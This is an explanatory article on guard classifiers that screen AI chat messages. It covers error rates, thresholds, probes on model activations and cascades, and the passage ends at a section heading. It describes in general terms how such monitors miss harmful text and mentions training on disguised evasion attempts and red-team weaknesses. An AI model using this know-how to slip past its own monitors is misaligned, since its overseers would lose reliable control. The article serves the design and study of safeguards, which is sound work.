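# Per-turn guard classifiers for chat: how they decide to block or pass a message, and what their errors cost

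## What does a per-turn guard do, and what counts as an error?

A guard classifier, or guard, is a machine-learning model that scores messages in a chat with an AI assistant by how likely they are to be harmful. Software around the assistant uses the score to pass or block a message. A per-turn guard produces a new score at every turn, which consists of one user message and the assistant's reply. Guards err by blocking some harmless messages and passing some harmful ones, and they process so much text that even small error rates affect many people. Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistants, reports in *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) that its classifiers process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words).

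### The path of a message

Suppose a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix. The software first sends the question to a guard, which scores it in what is called the input check. If the score is low enough, the question goes on to the chat model, which writes a reply. An output check then scores the reply, and the software shows or withholds it. Most production systems filter both the input and the output in this way, according to *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), and each filter requires a separate run of the guard.

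Real products leave out or rearrange some of these steps. Drupal's *Moderation Guardrail*, an add-on for web-publishing software, checks only what the user writes, and by default only the latest message. If no moderation model is available, it stops the request. OpenAI returns one result for the input and another for the reply, and leaves the developer to decide what to do with them. When a reply streams onto the screen word by word, these results arrive only after the reply is finished, too late to stop the user reading it.

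Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an output check for streamed replies that updates its score at every token and cuts the reply off once the score passes a limit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt alone, then scores the reply in batches of tokens as the model produces them, always together with the prompt. On Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the checks also cover files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block (Anthropic, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*). A block on Fable 5 usually leads to a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead.

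Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but the models still answer some that a separate guard can catch. When Sharma and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a set of attempts to extract chemical-weapons information, the system refused 14% of them without classifiers and over 95% with input and output classifiers. A separate guard is also easier to revise, because its builders can retrain it without changing the chat model. The two defences overlap a good deal, though. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that guards catch the requests a chat model refuses more often than the ones it answers. Developers can also confuse the two, because on Fable 5 a classifier block and the model's own refusal both return the stop reason "refusal", and only an extra field names the classifier that fired (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026,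 *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*).

### What the policy rules out

Counting a guard's errors requires a written definition of "harmful". OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists thirteen categories with a short definition of each. The differences between categories can be small. Hateful content about a religion falls under "hate", but the same kind of content about chess players falls under "harassment" because chess players are not a protected group.

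Other policies restrict different content. The categories in *Moderation & Guardrailing*, from the French AI company Mistral, include detailed or tailored medical, legal and financial advice. A bank might want its chatbot to block medical questions, but a clinic using the same category would block questions from its own patients. Sharma and colleagues wrote their policy (they call it a constitution) as two lists, one of restricted content, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and one of permitted content, such as explaining high-school chemistry. They consider the permitted list essential for limiting refusals of harmless requests.

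Operators sometimes set a guard to block harmless messages on purpose. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the rules and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The revised guard still blocks some content that is very probably benign, as a safety margin. Anthropic calls these blocks false positives, although the guard is doing what its builders intended.

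### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A guard's score usually runs from 0 to 1, and the system acts when the score is at or above a threshold. In an example from Mistral's documentation, the threshold is 0.1 for both sexual content and self-harm. A message that scores 0.3 for sexual content and 0.05 for self-harm violates only the sexual content threshold, but one violation is enough to block the request. Developers can set the threshold for each category. A score of 0.3 means that 30% of such messages are harmful only if the score is calibrated, meaning that somebody has checked that it can be read as a probability.

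A harmless message that the guard flags is a false block, or false positive. A harmful message that it passes is missed harm, or a false negative. The counts below are invented only to define the measures.

| 1,000 messages (invented counts) | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 | 10 (missed harm) | 50 |
| Harmless | 38 (false blocks) | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

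The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the guard flags, here 38 of 950, or 4%. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful messages that it passes, 10 of 50, or 20%. Recall is the share of harmful messages that it flags, 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, 40 of 78, or 51%. The flag rate is the share of all messages that it flags, 78 of 1,000, or 7.8%. The base rate is the share of all messages that are harmful, 50 of 1,000, or 5%.

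A 4% false-positive rate means that the guard blocks 4% of harmless messages. In the table, these mistakes make up nearly half of all blocks, because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones nineteen to one. The flag rate is easier to measure than the other rates because an operator can read it straight from the logs. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, a figure that didn't require anyone to judge the messages. Measuring precision requires someone to review the flagged messages, and measuring recall requires a search for harm among the ones that passed.

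Changing the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. Here are five messages, again with invented scores.

| Message | Harmful? | Score | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a threat to scare my neighbour into moving | Yes | 0.92 | Flag | Flag |
| Which household cleaners are dangerous to mix? | No | 0.55 | Pass | Flag (false block) |
| My ex blocked me. How do I find her new address? | Yes | 0.45 | Pass (missed harm) | Flag |
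| How do I kill a process that has frozen? | No | 0.35 | Pass | Pass |
| How long should I boil an egg? | No | 0.02 | Pass | Pass |

At a threshold of 0.6, the guard blocks no harmless messages but misses the request for the address. At 0.4, it catches that request but also blocks the question about cleaners. A threshold of 0.5 would produce both errors. No threshold gets all five messages right, because a harmless message scores higher than a harmful one. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so it never increases missed harm or reduces false blocks.

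The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve shows these trade-offs by plotting the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis for each possible threshold. For the five messages, the curve is a staircase that starts at (0, 0), where the guard flags nothing. As the threshold drops, the guard catches the threat, and the curve rises to (0, ½). The guard then wrongly blocks the cleaners question, which moves the curve right to (⅓, ½), and catches the address request, which moves it up to (⅓, 1). From there the curve runs along the top to (1, 1), where the guard flags everything. The area under the curve is 5/6, or about 0.83, because the guard ranks the harmful message higher in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless message. A perfect ranking would score 1, and random scores would average 0.5.

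Choosing a threshold means choosing a point on the guard's curve. Reducing both kinds of error takes a guard with a better curve, and one product may have several curves of quite different quality. OpenAI reports a related measure for each of its categories, the area under a plot of precision against recall, which is 0.95 for sexual content and 0.64 for threatening harassment.

### Message, exchange or conversation

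The error rates also depend on whether one counts single messages, exchanges (a user message with the reply it received) or whole conversations. Suppose the 1,000 invented messages above came from 100 conversations with ten user messages each, and the guard checked only the users' messages. The chat model refused 35 of the 50 harmful requests and answered the other 15, which makes 15 harmful exchanges. The guard had flagged 9 of them. It also flagged at least one message in 18 of the 20 conversations that contained a harmful request. Of the 80 entirely harmless conversations, 24 had at least one false block.

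| Unit (invented counts) | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Message | 38 of 950 (4%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Exchange | 69 of 985 (7%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Conversation | 24 of 80 (30%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

Every row is calculated from the same 78 flags, so a seller of this guard who quotes 4% and a critic who quotes 30% would both be correct.

A prompt can be labelled malicious even when the exchange it produces is harmless. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of about 6,000 prompts on seven freely downloadable chat models, in which an AI judge marked whether each reply complied with a malicious request. Just over half of the prompts were labelled "malicious" in their source datasets, but only 3.66% of the 41,944 prompt-reply pairs were judged harmful. The two sets of labels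 agreed on 50.46% of pairs, and most of the disagreement came from prompts labelled malicious that received safe replies. Some of the disagreement arose because two of the four source datasets use "malicious" for attempts to override the model's instructions, whether or not the request is dangerous.

Mishra and colleagues also tested existing guards against the exchange labels. WildGuard, an openly available guard, had a precision of 6% when given the prompt alone and 50% when given the reply too, while its recall fell from 84% to 74%. At least one of the seven chat models gave a harmful reply to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. The error rate per exchange therefore depends on both the guard and the chat model, and may change if either is replaced.

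A guard that scores a reply without its prompt may also flag a refusal. OpenAI warns that this can happen if the refusal discusses the harmful subject.

Most guards classify individual prompts, replies or turns and combine the results afterwards, according to *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The verdict on a whole conversation therefore depends on the rule for combining them. The table above uses the simplest rule, under which one flag anywhere marks the whole conversation. Published figures also use different units. The technology news site CMOtech UK reported Anthropic's statement that fallbacks from Fable 5 occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is not comparable with the 0.05% of traffic in Cunningham and colleagues' paper, because the units differ and the two systems do not block the same subjects.

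### Who decides what was harmful

All of these counts assume that somebody knows which messages are harmful. In practice, a person or another AI model labels them, and labellers differ. Two people each labelled the same 1,050 exchanges for Mishra and colleagues. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. They agreed on 92.57% of the exchanges. These figures imply that the first person marked 68 exchanges that the second did not, and the second marked 10 that the first did not. If a guard copied the second person's labels exactly, it would miss 42% of the exchanges that the first person marked as harmful. A guard that copied the first person's labels would have a false-positive rate of about 7% when measured against the second's.

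People agree less about borderline messages. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) selected prompts from a widely used safety dataset to which a set of classifiers had given a harm probability between 0.35 and 0.65. They had people relabel 1,275 of these, and the new labels matched the old ones for 72%. Where several people had labelled the same prompt, their agreement was 0.55 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Ferrao and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so agreement should be much higher on ordinary traffic, but guards make many of their mistakes on hard cases. Some whole subjects are contentious. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of disability-related harms, annotators disputed 27.2% of 525 labels on model replies, with an average kappa of 0.31.

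*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) separates the reasons for such disputes, using 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for the safety of the assistant's reply. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user behaved badly, even if the reply was fine. Clearer instructions about what to rate would help there. Others objected when the assistant changed the subject instead of refusing outright. The instructions didn't cover that case, so the policy needs a sentence on it. Age and education groups also differed over what they would accept, and rewriting the policy only decides which group's view applies. Replacing people with AI labellers does not remove the disagreement, since pairs of language models gave conflicting labels for 10–20% of items in a set of replies about drugs and weapons.

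Qwen3Guard, an openly available guard, has labels for safe and unsafe messages and a third, "Controversial", for messages that could reasonably be judged either way depending on context or policy. Its strict mode treats controversial messages as unsafe, and its loose mode treats them as safe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) found that strict mode fits the labels of one public test set, Aegis, while loose mode fits those of another, from OpenAI. An operator who tested strict mode on OpenAI's set would record false blocks on the kind of message that is correct to block under Aegis's stricter policy.

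## How does a guard turn a message into a score?

A guard is a neural network that processes a message as a sequence of tokens. For each token, the network computes a long list of numbers, called activations, that represent the token in its context. In most designs, the last step reduces these activations to a single number, the logit, which is positive when the text looks harmful and negative when it doesn't. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), converts a logit z into a score between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 3 gives 0.95, and a logit of −4 gives 0.02.

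Guards differ in where the activations come from, which examples the builders train on, and how much computing they do before the score appears.

### One score for each kind of harm

Commercial moderation services usually return several scores at once. OpenAI's model accepts text and images, and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, plus one overall flag. According to OpenAI, it also reports whether the text or the image triggered each category. Mistral AI's first service, described in *Mistral Moderation API* (2024), was a language model trained to sort text into nine categories. Its successor, described in *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026), also detects jailbreaking (attempts to get round the chat model's rules) and accepts up to about 128,000 tokens, enough for a very long conversation.

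To decide whether to pass or block a message, software must combine the category scores into one. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) used the highest. A message that scores 0.30 for harassment, 0.25 for violence and almost nothing elsewhere gets an overall score of 0.30. Under this rule, moderate scores in two categories count no more than a moderate score in one. Adding a category can raise the overall score but never lower it, so at a fixed threshold it can only add flags, whether right or wrong.

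OpenAI's *Moderation* guide advises developers to start with the overall flag, then use the category scores to route messages or fill queues for human review. *OpenAI Moderation*, a developer documentation page from Mozilla.ai, describes these scores as calibrated. Developers would still have to check this on their own product's traffic, because scores calibrated on one mix of messages may not be calibrated on another.

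Developers who use such a service can't change what "harassment" covers. Inan and colleagues also objected that the moderation tools available in 2023 didn't distinguish between a user asking for something and an assistant providing it.

### A model that writes "safe" or "unsafe"

Inan and colleagues at Meta dealt with both complaints by putting the policy into the guard's input. Their guard, Llama Guard, is the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 with further training for this one job. Its input contains a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant, the conversation, and the format for the answer. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line with the numbers of the violated categories. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing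 one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe under the criminal planning category.

A guard that is a language model can take its score from the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token. "Safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens in Llama Guard's vocabulary, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first token can serve as the score. Other tokens may take up some of the probability, and a developer can correct for this by dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the sum of the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". Agentpedia, a site for developers, gives code that does the same for Shieldstral, a Mistral guard that answers "yes" or "no" to a question about the policy. If "yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "no" has 0.20, the score is 0.60 / 0.80, or 0.75. This is again a sigmoid, applied to the difference between the logits of the two words.

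A model trained on one list of categories might memorise it. To prevent this, Inan and colleagues deleted categories that the message did not violate from some copies of Llama Guard's training examples. In other copies they deleted every category that the message did violate and changed the label to "safe". They also shuffled the numbering. An operator can therefore give Llama Guard a different policy without retraining it, and can add two to four examples for each category. To score one category alone, an operator can list only that category, though scoring ten categories this way takes ten runs.

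Meta's in-house testers labelled 13,997 prompts and replies for Llama Guard. Newer guards of the same type use far more data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes 1.19 million training examples, many of them written and labelled by other language models. They include matched pairs such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard does not learn to treat the word "make" as a sign of harm. In addition to its verdict, Qwen3Guard also labels whether the assistant's reply was a refusal, which helps operators avoid blocking refusals.

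The Qwen team also found that the mix of training examples shifts the verdicts. Doubling the share of safe examples made the guard pass some borderline messages that it had flagged when safe and unsafe examples were equally common. The team used this effect to create the "Controversial" label. They trained a strict and a lenient model on one half of their data by varying the mix. Both models then labelled the other half, and any example on which they disagreed became "Controversial". The team then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The label therefore marks messages whose verdict depends on the training mix, as a rough substitute for messages that people with different policies would dispute.

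### Guards that reason first

Llama Guard gives its verdict in the first word it generates. A reasoning guard generates an analysis first, so its verdict depends on that analysis as well as on the message. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work this way and apply a policy that the developer supplies.

*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes ARBITER, a guard that writes both a harmless and a harmful reading of a prompt before labelling it. Given the question "How do I kill a process that has frozen?", it would first write the best harmless reading (the user wants to close a program), then the most plausible harmful one, using at most 24 tokens for each. ARBITER then compares the two readings in up to 40 tokens, chooses one, and returns a label. If the label is "unsafe", it also lists the words in the prompt that support it.

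Writing out its reasoning slows a guard down. On the same 500 prompts and a single Nvidia H100 chip, ARBITER took 0.664 seconds per prompt, while a guard that answered directly took 0.067. If the product waits for the input check before starting the chat model, the user waits about 0.6 seconds longer at every turn than with the direct guard. In an earlier study cited by Islam and colleagues, which used different hardware, a single sentence of reasoning added 35% to the delay, compared with 171% for unrestricted reasoning.

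It is less clear how much the delay improves accuracy. Islam and colleagues report F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 100 for a perfect guard. On Aegis 2.0, a public set of labelled prompts, a guard that answered directly scored 83.9 and ARBITER scored 87.1. But ARBITER also uses a new training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce), which keeps the long reasoning text from outweighing the one-word label. With an ordinary loss, the same two-sided reasoning scored only 77.8. The researchers did not try the new loss on a guard without reasoning, so the gain may come more from the loss than from the reasoning. When they trained on a different dataset and tested on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the direct guard scored higher, at 71.9 to ARBITER's 68.8.

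ARBITER's written analysis also doesn't always match its verdict. Two people checked its reasoning on 200 prompts and found that its comparison of the two readings of each prompt agreed with its final label about 85% of the time.

### Training examples written from rules

All these guards learn from labelled examples, and the labels reflect a particular policy, so the examples may need new labels if the policy changes. Sharma and colleagues generate the examples from the policy itself, using their constitution's lists of restricted and permitted content. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse writes queries for each item on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes any refusals from the answers.

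Software then translates and paraphrases the examples to produce more of them, and another model writes disguised versions based on known ways of evading guards. The researchers add ordinary harmless text collected from contractors, not from Claude's users. Finally, they train a language model to classify the text. When the rules change, they can edit the lists and run the process again. In their tests, guards improved with more generated data and a wider range of transformations, and larger guards did better.

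*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the idea to an openly available guard that checks only prompts. Its builders wrote 46 policies, 29 for harmful content and 17 for harmless content such as schoolwork or programming. They divided the policies into 2,940 subcategories and generated examples for each, about 1.26 million in total.

| Type of example in HaloGuard's data | Share |
|---|---|
| Harmful | 35.0% |
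| Harmless, but close to a harmful subject | 47.9% |
| Ordinary harmless requests | 17.2% |

Nearly half of the data therefore consists of hard negatives, which are harmless messages that resemble harmful ones. The builders pair each harmful prompt with a harmless one that has the same subject and vocabulary but a different purpose. For arson, the policy lists terms such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern", along with people who use them innocently, including fire investigators. A guard that flagged the word "accelerant" would get one of the two prompts wrong, so training pushes it to look for the purpose. The builders also include both harmful and harmless prompts in each of the 46 languages, so that the guard does not flag a prompt merely for being in Thai, for example.

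Generated text tends to be tidier and more explicit than what people type, so a guard can learn the generator's style along with the policy. HaloGuard therefore models each generated prompt on the length, tone and wording of a real one. Anthropic's method has the same problem, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could improve their classifiers.

### Scoring a reply as it streams

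Most guards of the Llama Guard type judge finished text. To stop a reply midway, an operator would have to run the guard repeatedly. The Qwen team simulated this by resubmitting the reply so far after every 32 new tokens. At that rate, a reply of 1,024 tokens takes 32 runs, and the guard processes 16,896 tokens, more than sixteen times the length of the reply. A streaming guard instead keeps its work on earlier tokens in memory and scores each new token.

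Training such a guard is harder, because labels normally apply to a whole reply. Suppose two replies open with the same paragraph about how locks work, then one gives advice on oiling them and the other explains how to break into a neighbour's house. The usual training loss, binary cross-entropy, is −ln p for a harmful reply and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the guard's score. If the loss applies at every token, each token in the shared paragraph contributes −ln p − ln(1 − p) across the two replies, which is smallest when p = 0.5. Training therefore pushes the score of a harmless paragraph up to 0.5. At a threshold of 0.5, the guard would cut off both replies before either contained anything harmful.

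Sharma and colleagues' streaming classifier uses a loss of this kind. It adds up the cross-entropy at every token, because the classifier has to predict from a reply's opening whether the full reply will be harmful. Predicting early can stop a reply before the harm appears, but it also risks flagging harmless openings. To reduce that risk, the researchers gradually changed the loss from using the score at each token to using the highest score so far, completing the change by three-quarters of the way through training. The highest score matches real use, where a flag cannot be withdrawn. With this loss, a high score early in a harmless reply also raises the loss at every later token. They made the change gradually because training on the maximum alone can be unstable.

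The Qwen team instead located where the harm begins in each unsafe reply. Several language models wrote continuations from each point in the reply, and the ordinary version of Qwen3Guard judged the results. The team marked a point as unsafe if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a larger model, shown only the text so far, also judged it unsafe. They added the second check because some models drift into harmful text from an innocent beginning. Tokens before the first unsafe point count as safe in training. People marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in 813 test replies, and the guard's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. On average, the streaming version scored about two F1 points lower than the version that reads the finished text.

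Streaming also gives a guard many chances to make a mistake, and one falsely high score is enough to end a harmless reply. If one harmless token in 100,000 got such a score, independently of the others, about 1% of harmless 1,000-token replies would be cut off. Qwen3Guard reduces this risk by flagging a reply only when it rates two consecutive tokens as unsafe or controversial. If errors were independent, this rule would lower the risk to about one reply in 10 million. But neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context, so errors probably come in runs and the benefit is likely to be much smaller.

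### Probes on the chat model's activations

A probe avoids the expense of a separate language model by using activations that the chat model has already computed. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and applies the sigmoid:

pₜ = σ(w · xₜ + b)

Here xₜ is the list of activations at token t, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and pₜ is the score for the exchange up to that token. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. But a probe's weights fit only one chat model, so a new chat model needs a new probe.

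Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the basic recipe. First, they average the logits of the latest 16 tokens during training:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

In an invented example, fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8. The odd token would score 0.9997 on its own and end the reply, but the average logit is −3.25, which gives a score of 0.04. Averaging also delays detection. If the text turns harmful and the logits rise from −4 to 3, the average takes ten tokens to rise above zero. In live use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window. It blends each new logit into a running average, so only one number has to be stored.

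Their second change concerns the harmless opening. The loss still compares the score at each position with the label of the whole exchange, but it gives each position a weight:

aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The sum runs over all positions s in the exchange. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high logits. Positions that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, and the position it scores as most harmful gets the most. The table shows the effect on an invented exchange with three positions, whose averaged logits are −4, −4 and 3.

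| True label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.69 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe has done well, because it gave low scores to a harmless opening and a high score once the harm began. Equal weights would still penalise it heavily for the low scores on the opening, while the softmax weights barely penalise it. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the last position is a false alarm that would have cut off the reply, and the softmax weights nearly triple the penalty for it.

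Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Averaging and weighting each reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, and using both worked best. The finished probe almost matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small chat model, but flagged more harmless scientific questions.

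Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) faced a similar choice between averages and peaks in very long prompts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, they trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that judges a whole prompt must combine its tokens into one score. A request of 20 tokens inside 900,000 tokens of computer code hardly affects a plain average, but if the probe takes the maximum instead, any of those 900,000 tokens could cause a false alarm. The probes below were trained only on short prompts.

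| How the probe combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention (a weighted average with learned weights) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Maximum | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over any 10 tokens, with learned weights | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Kramár and colleagues selected the last design for further tests. Like Anthropic's averaging, it needs high scores from several neighbouring tokens, but the rest of the text does not dilute those scores. Training the attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem. The probe then missed 1.3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of harmless long prompts, but training was 22 times as expensive.

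### Cascades

A cascade runs a guard that needs little compute on every prompt, and one that needs more only where it is likely to change the answer. Kramár and colleagues use a probe as the first guard and a language model as the second, with two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes a prompt that scores at or below the lower threshold and flags one that scores at or above the upper threshold. The language model decides the prompts in between. Moving the thresholds apart sends more prompts to the language model, which takes more compute.

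Their best results came from sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models. The cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, on a measure that penalises false blocks on ordinary traffic most heavily. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the ranking of the systems is uncertain. Beyond a certain point, sending more prompts to Flash made the results worse. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. That figure probably comes from a different setting than the 8%, because sending 8% of prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them, if the prompts sent were of average length.

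Anthropic's system of January 2026 also starts with a probe, but it does not let the probe block anything alone. Cunningham and colleagues set one threshold for escalation, and the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic above it to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

A second threshold, on this combined figure, decides whether to block. Here are three invented cases.

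| Probe logit | Classifier logit | Final logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | −1.25 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.45 | 0.92 |
| 6 | −4 | 1.50 | 0.82 |

In the first case, the classifier's low score outweighs a mildly raised score from the probe. In the third, the probe's score is so high that the combined score stays high despite a low score from the classifier. Most escalations end like the first case. Out of 100,000 requests, the probe would escalate about 5,500 and the system would flag about 50, so fewer than one escalation in a hundred leads to a block. The probe can therefore have a much lower threshold for escalating than a guard that blocks messages directly would have for blocking. It needs one, because the second stage checks only what the probe escalates. If a probe escalated 95% of harmful exchanges and the second stage caught 98% of those, the cascade would catch 93%.

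An earlier version of the cascade used a small separate classifier as its first stage, which took about a third as much compute as the second, and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. It therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of running the larger classifier on everything, with the first stage accounting for 77% of the total. A probe takes almost no compute, so a cascade that starts with one and escalates 5.5% of traffic uses about 0.055 times the compute, an eighth as much as the earlier version. This matches the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report over the earlier cascade. They also report a reduction of about 40-fold over the single exchange classifier they started from, but part of that came from a newer model and more efficient software, which had already cut the larger classifier's compute to about a third.

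The systems that use less compute showed no obvious loss of protection. Paid testers found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against the single exchange classifier, five in 569,000 against the earlier cascade, and one in 198,000 against the final system. These counts are too small to show which system is strongest.

| | Anthropic's cascade | Google DeepMind's cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Text checked | Prompt and reply, during streaming | Prompt only |
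| Subject | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
| Share sent to the second stage | About 5.5% of production traffic | About 8% of test cases |
| Second stage | Classifier trained for the task | General model with a written prompt |
| Final decision on those cases | Weighted sum of both logits | Second stage alone |
| Can the probe flag alone? | No | Yes |

### Why different errors help

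Averaging two guards' logits reduces mistakes only to the extent that the guards make different ones. Suppose each guard's logits for harmless messages follow a bell curve with a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, and the threshold is a logit of 0. Each guard alone flags 2.3% of harmless messages. The average of their logits has the same mean but a smaller variance of 4 × (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the correlation between the two guards' logits. If ρ is 0.9, the pair still flags 2.0% of harmless messages. If ρ is 0.3, it flags 0.7%, because a harmless message that gets a high logit from one guard often gets a low logit from the other.

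Cunningham and colleagues found this pattern in their own guards. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the scores of two separate classifiers did with each other. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two separate classifiers brought only a modest gain and took more compute. All three guards were trained on essentially the same examples, so the difference probably comes from their inputs. The probe uses the activations of the chat model that is writing the reply, while the other two process the text from scratch.

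The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same attacks they used to compare the pairs, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would on new attacks. This matters little for the pair that combines the probe with the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked nearly as well. They also measured the correlations on attack attempts, so the correlations are better evidence about missed harm than about false blocks.

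Google DeepMind's results suggest the same thing, though less strongly. Its cascade gives Flash's answer on every prompt that it sends to Flash, so it can have a lower error than Flash alone only if the probe does better than Flash on the prompts that the probe decides alone. Those are the prompts on which the probe is most confident.

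## How is the threshold chosen?

Somebody must choose the threshold score at which the system blocks a message. If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold depends on how much harm is done by blocking a harmless message and by passing a harmful one. But many guards' scores are poorly calibrated and these harms are hard to quantify, so developers often choose the threshold in other ways.

### The cost rule

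Suppose a calibrated guard gives a message a score of p, so that p is the probability that the message is harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false block and C_FN the cost of missed harm, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Blocking the message is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Passing it is a mistake with probability p, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking costs no more than passing when

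(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

Moving the terms with p to one side gives C_FP ≤ p × (C_FP + C_FN), so the system should block when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If missing a harmful message is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. Among messages that score exactly 0.01, the system blocks 99 harmless ones for every harmful one, so the harm done by the false blocks equals the harm prevented.

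Few operators can put a number on either cost, but the rule also shows what ratio between the two costs a chosen threshold implies. An operator who sets a calibrated guard's threshold at 0.9 is treating a false block as nine times worse than a missed harmful message, perhaps without intending to.

The threshold is lower when the response to a flag inconveniences harmless users less. Suppose the system can also hand a doubtful request to a less capable model, which is less inconvenient than a refusal but prevents only 80% of the harm.

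| Response (invented costs) | Cost if the message is harmless | Cost if it is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 0 | 99 |
| Fallback | 0.2 | 19.8 |
| Refuse | 1 | 0 |

Fallback has a lower expected loss than passing once p reaches 0.2 / (0.2 + 79.2), or about 0.0025, which is a quarter of the old threshold. Refusing has a lower expected loss than fallback only once p reaches 0.8 / (0.8 + 19.8), or about 0.039. The system therefore intervenes on more messages than before but refuses fewer, because it uses the fallback when p is between these two thresholds.

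The same costs can be used to compare whole guards. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, averages them over all traffic:

R = (1 − π) × false-positive rate + π × λ × false-negative rate

Here π is the base rate of harmful messages, and λ is how many times as bad it is to pass a harmful message as to block a harmless one. Hu tested general-purpose chat models and dedicated guards as moderators on about 200 items from each of seven public datasets. The table applies the formula to two of the chat models, assuming 5% of messages are harmful.

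| Moderator | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Cost if λ = 1 | Cost if λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| None (pass everything) | 0% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

OLMo has a lower weighted error than Qwen if both kinds of error count equally, but a higher one if missing a harmful message counts ten times as much as blocking a harmless one. With equal weights, passing every message without a moderator gives a lower weighted error than using either model. However, both models were using their default decisions, and a well-chosen threshold should never do worse than passing everything.

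### When a score is not a probability

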